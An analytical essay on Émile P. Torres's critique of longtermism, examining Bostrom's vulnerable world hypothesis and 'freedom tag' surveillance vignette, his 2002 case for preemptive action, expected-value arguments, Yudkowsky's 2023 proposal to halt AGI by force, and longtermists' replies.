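# Émile P. Torres's critique of longtermist security proposals and the TESCREAL framing

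## Longtermism, existential risk and Bostrom's surveillance scenario

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, and a prominent critic of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres once defended that view but now argues that its reasoning could justify global surveillance, preemptive violence and other extreme measures for the sake of humanity's far future. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have grouped longtermism with six other ideologies under the label TESCREAL. Much of the dispute concerns a few texts by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, especially a 2019 paper in which he imagined a world where everyone wears a recording device around the neck.

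Organised longtermism grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In Population Balance's podcast interview *Highway to Hell*, Torres describes EA's key idea in much the same terms as its members do. Longtermists add three premises: future people matter as much as present ones, there may be vastly more of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism goes further. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defines it as the view that the most important feature of present actions is their impact on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend one version about the value of actions and another about what people ought to do. A reader could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by believing in moral constraints, which limit what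 people may do to one another even when breaking them would produce a better outcome.

Many longtermists conclude that people should work to reduce existential risk. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, he classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style state that lasted a decade, as "endurable", while adding that endurable did not mean acceptable. By contrast, a permanent end to technological progress would count as an existential disaster even if nobody died of it. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gives a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020) that covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes.

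Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the risk must stay low because small risks accumulate. If the risk of catastrophe remains at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent a century and halves every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe stays near 98 per cent however long the future lasts. Humanity's protection therefore has to last beyond any single dangerous period.

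### Torres's route through the movement

Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and traces their interest in the end of the world to talk of the Rapture during those years. They kept that interest after leaving the religion. According to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Torres worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk. In 2017 they published an introductory book on existential risks. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres recalls that for roughly a decade nearly all their academic research promoted longtermism, and that they gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute and published dozens of articles.

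Torres wrote about surveillance before becoming a critic of Bostrom. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argued that new technologies were giving non-state actors unprecedented destructive power, and considered the proposal that states respond with mass surveillance. Torres objected that the same technologies also weaken a state's ability to enforce the law. The only plausible escape Torres saw was a "supersingleton", a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom cites this chapter in his own 2019 paper, where he lists the benefits of stronger surveillance and global governance. Both were working on the same problem, and Torres's solution was at least as ambitious as Bostrom's.

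Torres began to doubt longtermism in 2018, when they read *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. Häggström was broadly sympathetic to longtermism but uneasy about what politicians might do if they took some of Bostrom's calculations literally. Torres publicly broke with longtermism a few days before Christmas 2019, writing on social media that its wide acceptance would end in catastrophe, and published a long critique in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021. In the Truthdig essay, Torres treats Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2019 as early warning signs but grants that nobody in the movement was then calling for mass surveillance or preemptive violence.

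Torres has since written about the history of existential-risk research as well as attacking it. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe a first wave of research with an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, followed by a second that grew out of longtermism and had close ties to EA. (Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, perhaps into a new kind of being.) The chapter's title comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which he writes that the worst wars and epidemics, though tragic for those they struck, are mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

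### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea or invention, and people cannot put it back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than particular care.

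Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and it later emerged that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. In this scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the expelled students speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using police raids, paid informers and perhaps on-the-spot executions for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse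 and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom generalises from the example to the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both phrases.

Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of all people or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the 2019 population is more than a billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold far below existential catastrophe because he wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change.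 He thinks that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, with existential catastrophe as the threshold, but sets it aside. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore accept his case for surveillance, since it does not rest on counting the trillions who might live in the far future.

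The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States have only a limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for stopping dangerous acts before they happen. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has only a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
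- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that this residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion. Easy nukes would therefore be fatal even though almost nobody wants to blow up a city.

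A world can also be vulnerable in other ways. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, as nuclear weapons would have during the Cold War if either side could have destroyed the other's arsenal in a single attack. It might give millions of ordinary people an incentive to do small harms that add up, as in a much more severe version of global warming. Or it might have a hidden danger that even cautious, well-coordinated scientists would miss. Surveillance of individuals is mainly relevant to cases like easy nukes, and Bostrom concedes that it could make conflict between states worse.

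### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Civilisation is not necessarily doomed if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom lists four possible remedies: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology. He thinks stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and, if it succeeded, would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development, but he thinks this would mostly gain time.

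Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would require. It could be one, hundreds or many thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the residual would save the world in only a small share of the possible cases, because it shifts the residual by just three-tenths of an order of magnitude.

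That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom thinks some dangers would require both. If a pathogen were so lethal that a single release could kill billions, one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everybody else. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The hypothesis does not by itself require the global authority to be democratic or fully legitimate. He writes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency would in theory satisfy it.

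### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what very intensive preventive policing could look like with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", after the prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device hung around the neck and covered in cameras and microphones that point in many directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time.

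When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, and may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers watch the officers to prevent abuse.

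Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person came to cost about US$140 a year, covering the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is around 1.1 trillion dollars a year for the population of 2019. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at that price, since it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons.

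Bostrom also suggests that societies could drift into such a system through a series of conveniences, or that a frightening discovery could push governments into a crash programme. Without universal monitoring, states might resort to other extreme measures, such as locking up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would likely give strong support to imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In a footnote he suggests a partial alternative to prison, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags.

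Such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore discusses building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" that somebody might activate, and he suggests safeguards, such as a design that operates only when several independent parties consent. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the protection gained.

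### Bostrom's caveats

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. He offers the details of the freedom tag only as an illustration, and says he chose its Orwellian name on purpose, to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have.

Bostrom warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. Ubiquitous surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives nowhere to hide. People who felt constantly recorded might also become guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, he writes, that could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never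 permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. It might also become rigid or drift away from the public interest. In a footnote he allows that stronger policing or global governance could even raise the world's total vulnerability, for instance if leaders empowered by surveillance were more prone to foolish decisions.

Bostrom gives these dangers much less space than the case on the other side. He says that he leaves most of them out because they are already well known, not because the objections are weak. He concludes that the hypothesis supplies a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. He suggests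 starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials, but warns that these would cover only some of the threats. Readers have disagreed about what his position amounts to. In a comment defending the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author maintains that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if such black balls exist.

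### The 2002 passage on preemptive action

Seventeen years earlier, Bostrom had written about force between states. Section 9.3 of *Existential Risks*, headed "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action", takes its example from molecular nanotechnology. In this example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. It is now clear that self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere will be much easier to make than any defence against them. Plans for the robots may already be on the internet and other laboratories are close behind, so somebody will release such a robot sooner or later.

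Bostrom proposes international regulation first, with temporary but effective limits on how anyone may use assemblers and a thorough monitoring programme. Other nations should press any country that refuses to join, and if all persuasion fails, they would have to use or threaten force. In this extreme case, he argues, the need to prevent humankind's destruction overrides the normal prohibition on violating sovereignty. A preemptive strike becomes "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", even against a country that has attacked nobody, because he considers its decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation an act of aggression.

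Bostrom qualifies these claims. He writes that a strike on a sovereign nation is "not a move to be taken lightly", and he limits the argument to cases where failing to act would, with high probability, lead to existential catastrophe. The intervention should use no more force than is needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He adds that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them will bear little or no blame for their leaders' actions. Bostrom hopes the situation never arises. He wants the moral debate to happen in advance because democracies find it difficult to act before they have seen what is at stake, and in this case the first demonstration might be the catastrophe itself.

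Later in the same paper, Bostrom proposes a principle called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He describes it as at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral objectives. He also lists surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it can make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He notes that dictators could use it too, so he favours letting the public watch the agencies that watch it.

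## Torres's argument that longtermism could justify extreme security measures

Torres's best-known attack on longtermism is "Against longtermism", which *Aeon* published on 19 October 2021. Torres does not accuse longtermists there of planning atrocities. The charge is that somebody who sincerely held their beliefs would have a reason to commit or excuse them. Torres introduces the idea through Frank Ramsey, a brilliant Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died at 26, and whose death seems sad partly because of the work he never lived to do. Longtermists, Torres argues, think about humanity as a whole in the same way. The argument then runs as follows:

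1. Humanity has a potential of its own, separate from the potential of any individual person.
2. This potential is astronomically valuable, because the future could contain vast numbers of happy people, most of them perhaps digital minds living in computer simulations.
3. Losing it would therefore be the worst possible outcome, far worse than any disaster from which humanity eventually recovers.
4. So almost no means is off the table if it makes that loss less likely.

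Torres ends the argument with the examples of surveillance and preemptive war. Torres cites Bostrom's 2019 and 2002 papers to show that a founder of longtermism has already considered such measures.

The first three claims are about how good or bad various futures would be, so the conclusion about what people may do requires a further premise, that a good enough end justifies the means. Someone who accepts moral constraints could agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still refuse to kill innocent people to make it slightly less likely.

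Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, locates the danger in the combination of a techno-utopian vision with a "broadly utilitarian mode of moral reasoning". Torres says that roughly 70 per cent of effective altruists are utilitarians, and that MacAskill and Ord have described themselves as giving utilitarianism more credence than any other positive moral view. In a Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres accepts that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, so the argument is partly about a doctrine and partly about the people who hold it. The 2022 essay also limits its target to "radical" longtermism, as distinct from the moderate version that MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future*. Torres regards the moderate version as marketing, since MacAskill has said that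 he finds the radical one more sympathetic and probably right.

### The arithmetic of tiny risks

Torres relies on longtermists' own calculations to show how much a small reduction in risk might outweigh. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), which appeared three months before the *Aeon* essay, Torres quotes one by Greaves and MacAskill. They suppose that "only" 10¹⁴ people, or a hundred trillion, are still to come. Reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point means reducing it by one in a hundred million, so the expected benefit is

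10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives.

The two philosophers write that making it very slightly more likely that a hundred trillion future people will exist is as valuable as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that brings about this slight increase in likelihood. Torres says they would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

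The coin toss depends on two assumptions that many people reject. One is that creating a happy life does as much good as saving an existing one, which follows from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The other is that the value of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. Neither button harms anybody, so the example shows only that longtermists might neglect people who need help now, which is Torres's other main complaint about them. Torres connects neglect to violence in an interview with Farsight, a futures-studies magazine, arguing that because longtermism makes present suffering look trivial, believers could use it to justify inflicting more.

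Bostrom's numbers are much more extreme. Torres reports him as supposing a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ conscious beings will come to exist. In the paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the figure is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years of emulated human brains, which Bostrom converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Torres therefore overstates the number of lives by a factor of a hundred, though with numbers this large the slip hardly matters. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, which comes to 10²⁰ lives. His own assumptions actually give a far larger figure:

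10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Torres concludes that in Bostrom's example the right thing to do is "obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings". Bostrom compares the value of two outcomes but does not recommend sacrificing anybody, and he had also called his principle of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb. But Torres has some textual support for the harsher reading, since Bostrom has elsewhere described existential catastrophe as the one kind "that must be avoided at any cost". Taken literally and combined with the calculation in his example, that phrase would place few limits on what could be done to prevent such a catastrophe.

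### Häggström's example

In *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The evidence is credible, but the lunatic has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström writes that a president who accepted Bostrom's argument, and multiplied that chance by the number of lives at stake, might decide to launch a full-scale nuclear attack that killed everyone in Germany.

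This result follows even from population estimates much smaller than Bostrom's. With Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, which is more than Germany's population of about 83 million. Torres returns to Häggström's example in essay after essay, partly because Häggström is sympathetic to longtermism and so is hard to dismiss as an enemy of it.

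The calculation leaves out the effects of the attack itself. If destroying Germany raised the risk of human extinction by more than one in a million, perhaps by starting a wider nuclear war, the attack would be wrong by the same arithmetic. Torres had considered this answer in a mini-book released online in 2021. According to a reader's summary in *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread named after the book, Torres replied that the problem remains because a longtermist would still have to consider the attack. The reader thought this a weak objection, since anyone who compares the consequences of actions will consider some terrible ones. Another commenter took Torres to mean that longtermists might decide to go ahead if the facts were different. This is a more serious worry, because a president would have to estimate the side effects of a nuclear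 attack under pressure and with poor information, and a small error could reverse the answer.

In the 2022 essay, Torres also appeals to history, quoting the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that utopian ideologies invite genocide because, if a world in which everyone is happy forever has infinite value, a few million deaths can seem justified to achieve it. Torres also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's remark that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people. Torres grants that no radical longtermist was calling for anything like the attack on Germany. In Torres's view, the missing elements were a situation in which extreme measures seemed necessary and a person in that situation who took the literature seriously.

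Torres is predicting what some believer in longtermism might do in circumstances that had not yet arisen, so the absence of any such call in 2022 does not refute the prediction. The historical cases do not establish it either, because they show that people have used visions of a perfect future to excuse mass killing, but not how often people with such visions go on to kill.

### The charge that longtermism defeats itself

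Torres's second argument in *Aeon* would apply even if every longtermist respected moral constraints. To fulfil humanity's potential as Bostrom conceives it, people would have to colonise space and become posthuman, both of which need technology far beyond today's. Yet longtermists regard technology as the main source of existential risk. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from advanced AI alone at one in ten, while natural hazards such as asteroids contribute very little.

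Longtermists therefore want humanity to keep developing the kind of technology they think is most likely to destroy it. They cannot call for a permanent halt, because that would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Torres infers that longtermism may be incompatible with existential security, and that people who want humanity to survive may have to give up longtermism. Torres would instead slow or even stop technological innovation. Torres concedes that humanity will need advanced technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable in about a billion years, but thinks technology is much more likely to cause extinction long before then.

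Torres had made a similar case in the mini-book. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, reports in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism* (2021) that Torres called it "nuts" to keep developing technology as a defence against natural risks that longtermists consider tiny. It was less clear how far Torres wanted to reverse technological development; one commenter in the *Mere Ripples* thread thought the book might favour a return to pre-industrial technology, but had little confidence in that reading.

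The argument is effective against anyone who insists that humanity must reach the highest possible level of technology, but it has less force against a longtermist who only wants humanity to survive and keep its options open. Torres's alternative also raises the question of how anyone would enforce a worldwide halt. A single laboratory working in secret could still make the fatal discovery, and finding and stopping it would require at least some of the monitoring and international authority that Bostrom discusses. Torres's 2019 chapter proposed giving this job to a friendly superintelligence, but building one would itself require much more innovation.

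### How much of the case concerns surveillance

Surveillance takes up little room in most of these texts but gets more attention in the mini-book. By Belfield's account, Torres argued there against the "turnkey totalitarianism" of the vulnerable world paper and implied that longtermists are committed to such a policy. This is a stronger claim than the one in *Aeon*, where surveillance is only an example of what longtermists might come to accept. In the forum thread, Torres said the book's target was "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism that Torres finds throughout Bostrom's work. Torres still hoped then to rehabilitate longtermism, according to a closing line quoted by one of Belfield's commenters. By July 2021, Torres was advising readers of *Current Affairs* to care about the long term but not to be longtermists.

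The July essay is mostly about climate change and mentions surveillance in a single clause. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have recently suggested limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future, but says that Bostrom and others have "literally argued" that preemptive violence and a global surveillance system should remain options for fulfilling humanity's potential. In Salon's *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future* (2022), Torres writes one sentence on the subject, describing Bostrom as suggesting that the world "seriously consider" an invasive global system to protect civilisation from terrorists. Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) concentrates on total utilitarianism and the number of people who could live in space, and does not mention surveillance. The November essay on Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and longtermist donor whose exchange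 had just collapsed, has the longest passage, a couple of sentences in which Torres describes Bostrom as having merely "dabbled" with the idea.

That last verb is probably the fairest, since Bostrom left open whether the case for surveillance outweighs the case against it. A bigger difficulty is that Torres uses Bostrom's 2019 paper to illustrate what people might do for the sake of astronomical future value, but the paper's argument does not depend on such value. Rejecting longtermism would therefore not refute it.

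The 2002 passage on preemptive action is better evidence for Torres's case, although Häggström's example of the president does not meet Bostrom's condition that disaster be highly probable. Longtermism could still make surveillance harder to resist. If the devastation of civilisation might also destroy humanity's whole future, the loss of privacy, or even a greater risk of tyranny, will look smaller by comparison.

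### Yudkowsky's proposal

In a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres says that the worries of 2021 are no longer hypothetical. The chief evidence is an article published in *TIME* that March by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. AGI is a proposed AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Torres summarises Yudkowsky's remedy as an international treaty that would authorise military strikes on countries that might be developing AGI, even at the risk of a full nuclear exchange.

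Yudkowsky's own words largely support this. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power and no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent such training runs. Torres notes that Yudkowsky rules out nuclear first strikes, but asks what difference that makes if a conventional strike leads to a nuclear war anyway.

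Yudkowsky's plan closely resembles the one Bostrom sketched for nanotechnology in 2002, but it bears little resemblance to the high-tech panopticon. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold, rather than everyone's daily life. By 2023, he was advocating the kind of military force Torres feared, but the essay contains no comparable example for mass surveillance.

It is less clear that longtermism led Yudkowsky to this position. His stated reason in *TIME* was that everyone now alive would die, and someone who gave no weight to future generations could accept his plan if they accepted that forecast. Torres's better evidence is a social media exchange three days after the article appeared, in which someone asked Yudkowsky how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI. He replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population, "with room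 to spare", and a sustainable food supply. Under those conditions, there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres takes 40,000 as a cautious estimate of a viable population, subtracts it from the 8.054 billion people then alive, and concludes that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion deaths. The Taipei Times (2023) also reported the exchange, alongside Torres's warning about combining a utopian vision with the belief that ends justify means.

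A short online reply is weak evidence that someone supports a policy, and Yudkowsky may have meant only to say at what point all hope would be lost. But he was asked how many deaths are permissible and answered in terms of humanity's distant future, which is the pattern of reasoning Torres had described two years earlier.

The rest of the evidence in the essay is weaker. Somebody sent Torres the minutes of an invitation-only AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022, where participants had suggested imitating the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, posting bombs to AI companies and killing all AI researchers. One of these suggestions ends in "lol", and Torres admits it is not clear how serious the participants were. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan virology centre in 2019. He said he probably would if he could do it secretly, but he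 was imagining himself with a time machine, and his reason was that he thought there was a roughly even chance the centre had caused a few million deaths. He has also denied ever calling for individual terrorism. Torres reports several anonymous threats as well, including a message that an "EA superhero" would break their kneecaps. These are alarming, but it is unclear whether the senders cared about the far future or were simply angry with a critic.

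Torres had already proposed slowing or halting dangerous innovation, and Yudkowsky wants to halt AGI development, so they are closer on this point than the essay might suggest. They disagree about how much force a government may use to enforce a halt, and about whether the hope of reaching the stars should affect that limit.

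## Longtermists' replies and the points still in dispute

Longtermists who answered Torres complained that Torres misreports Bostrom and that longtermism does not lead to what Torres says it does. These complaints are separate because Bostrom could have recommended surveillance for reasons unrelated to the far future, and longtermism could be dangerous even if he never recommended anything.

### Did Bostrom recommend mass surveillance?

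Bostrom says that he did not advocate mass surveillance. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a reporter for Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, covered his TED talk in Vancouver and quoted him as saying that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He described it as an observation about what civilisation would need to survive a black ball, and conceded that surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks". The reporter nevertheless wrote that he had "argued in favour of mass surveillance" and had suggested fitting everyone with a freedom tag.

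Bostrom's defenders stress that his argument is conditional. It holds that if a weapon of mass destruction becomes easy to make, only extremely effective policing will stop somebody from using it. A reader can accept that and still oppose surveillance, either because such a weapon seems unlikely or because surveillance seems worse than the risk. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a version of the argument for *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe say they offer "no judgment" on how the considerations balance.

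They do, however, end by urging anyone able to influence policing or global governance to bear in mind that civilisation may need "fundamental changes" to protect it from dangerous inventions. The journal paper closes with almost the same sentence, but there Bostrom says that such changes may be the only way to achieve a "general ability" to stabilise civilisation, which leaves more room for narrower measures against particular dangers. In both versions he asks powerful people to consider that such changes may be necessary, but does not tell them to make the changes.

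Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom goes a little further, writing that people who take his argument into account should look more favourably than before on policies that strengthen these powers. As a reason to start early, he suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a cruder one begun in a panic. He limits his support to the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He therefore recommends leaning towards surveillance but doesn't say that anyone should build it. Torres has called the paper an "apparent endorsement" of global surveillance, which is too strong, but has also described it, accurately, as an argument for seriously considering such surveillance.

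Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both researchers on existential risk, were more concerned with how others might use the argument. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that their field relies too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They read Bostrom's paper as policy advice. It appeared in a policy journal, under a box of policy implications stating that general protection against such weapons "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom then took the idea to a TED audience, a popular podcast and *Aeon*. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily exploit the idea. They overstate their case when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", since he expresses no such preference, and the same box lists milder measures,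 such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that the public need not own DNA synthesis machines.

Cremer also wrote a forum post about the paper's reception, titled *Democratising Risk*, and readers argued about Bostrom in the comments. One called the paper's treatment of him very uncharitable because it gave the impression that he wanted these powers now. This commenter quoted at length Bostrom's warnings about despots and intolerant majorities. Another agreed that the argument was conditional but thought that many of its supporters believed the condition was probably true. A commenter defending the paper replied that Bostrom's intentions mattered less than who read him and what they took away, and that "turnkey totalitarianism" had been the centrepiece of his public interviews.

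The most constructive comment came from a reader who thought such papers should be either philosophy or policy analysis. The reader argued that if Bostrom was writing philosophy, he could have published in a philosophy journal and replaced the box with a warning against applying the argument directly. A policy analysis needed far more than half a dozen sentences on the dangers, and should have examined the history of totalitarian surveillance and how Bostrom's own system might fail. This seems right. Bostrom's caveats are clear enough to defend him against the charge of advocating the panopticon, but an official deciding whether to build one would learn much more from his paper about its benefits than its dangers.

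The paper's influence is a separate question. Cremer and Kemp point out that Boris Johnson cited Ord while British prime minister, and that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks. These examples show that the field has reached governments, but neither, as they describe it, concerns surveillance.

### Does longtermism require it?

In a 2021 reply to Torres's mini-book, Haydn Belfield granted that many of its criticisms of Bostrom were justified but denied that they applied to newer longtermists such as Ord. On surveillance, he argued that Bostrom worried about the wrong people. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come mostly from state militaries and large companies, and Belfield expected the dangers of new biotechnology and advanced AI to come from them too. If individuals and small groups pose a much smaller risk, monitoring everybody would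 bring little benefit and have enormous downsides.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar but sharper point, that the organisations most likely to create such hazards often also control the surveillance apparatus. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Bostrom himself gives Belfield's view some support. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, so governments with more control over their citizens may be more dangerous to one another.

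Belfield's reply works well against building a panopticon for the dangers he lists, but less well against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a future discovery that would give an individual the power of a military. Belfield saw this and considered a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon. He treated it as an instance of the old question of whether terrible stakes can justify terrible acts, and said that people who reject utilitarianism face it too. Bostrom's argument does not rest on future generations, so the case for a panopticon does not require longtermism. If Belfield is right about where the danger lies, longtermism alone does not justify building one.

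Longtermists also have a reason of their own to resist surveillance. Ord counts a dystopia from which humanity never escapes as an existential catastrophe, and Avital Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's institute when she replied to Torres, gives the example of a world regime whose surveillance is so effective that nobody can ever overthrow it. A longtermist must therefore count surveillance as a cause of existential risk as well as a protection against it. Suppose a system would reduce the risk of extinction by *a* and increase the risk of permanent tyranny by *b*, and suppose either disaster would cost *N* good future lives. The expected benefit is

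*N* × (*a* − *b*).

If *b* is larger than *a*, the system is a mistake whether *N* is a hundred trillion or 10⁵². A larger *N* makes the decision more important but doesn't change which answer is right.

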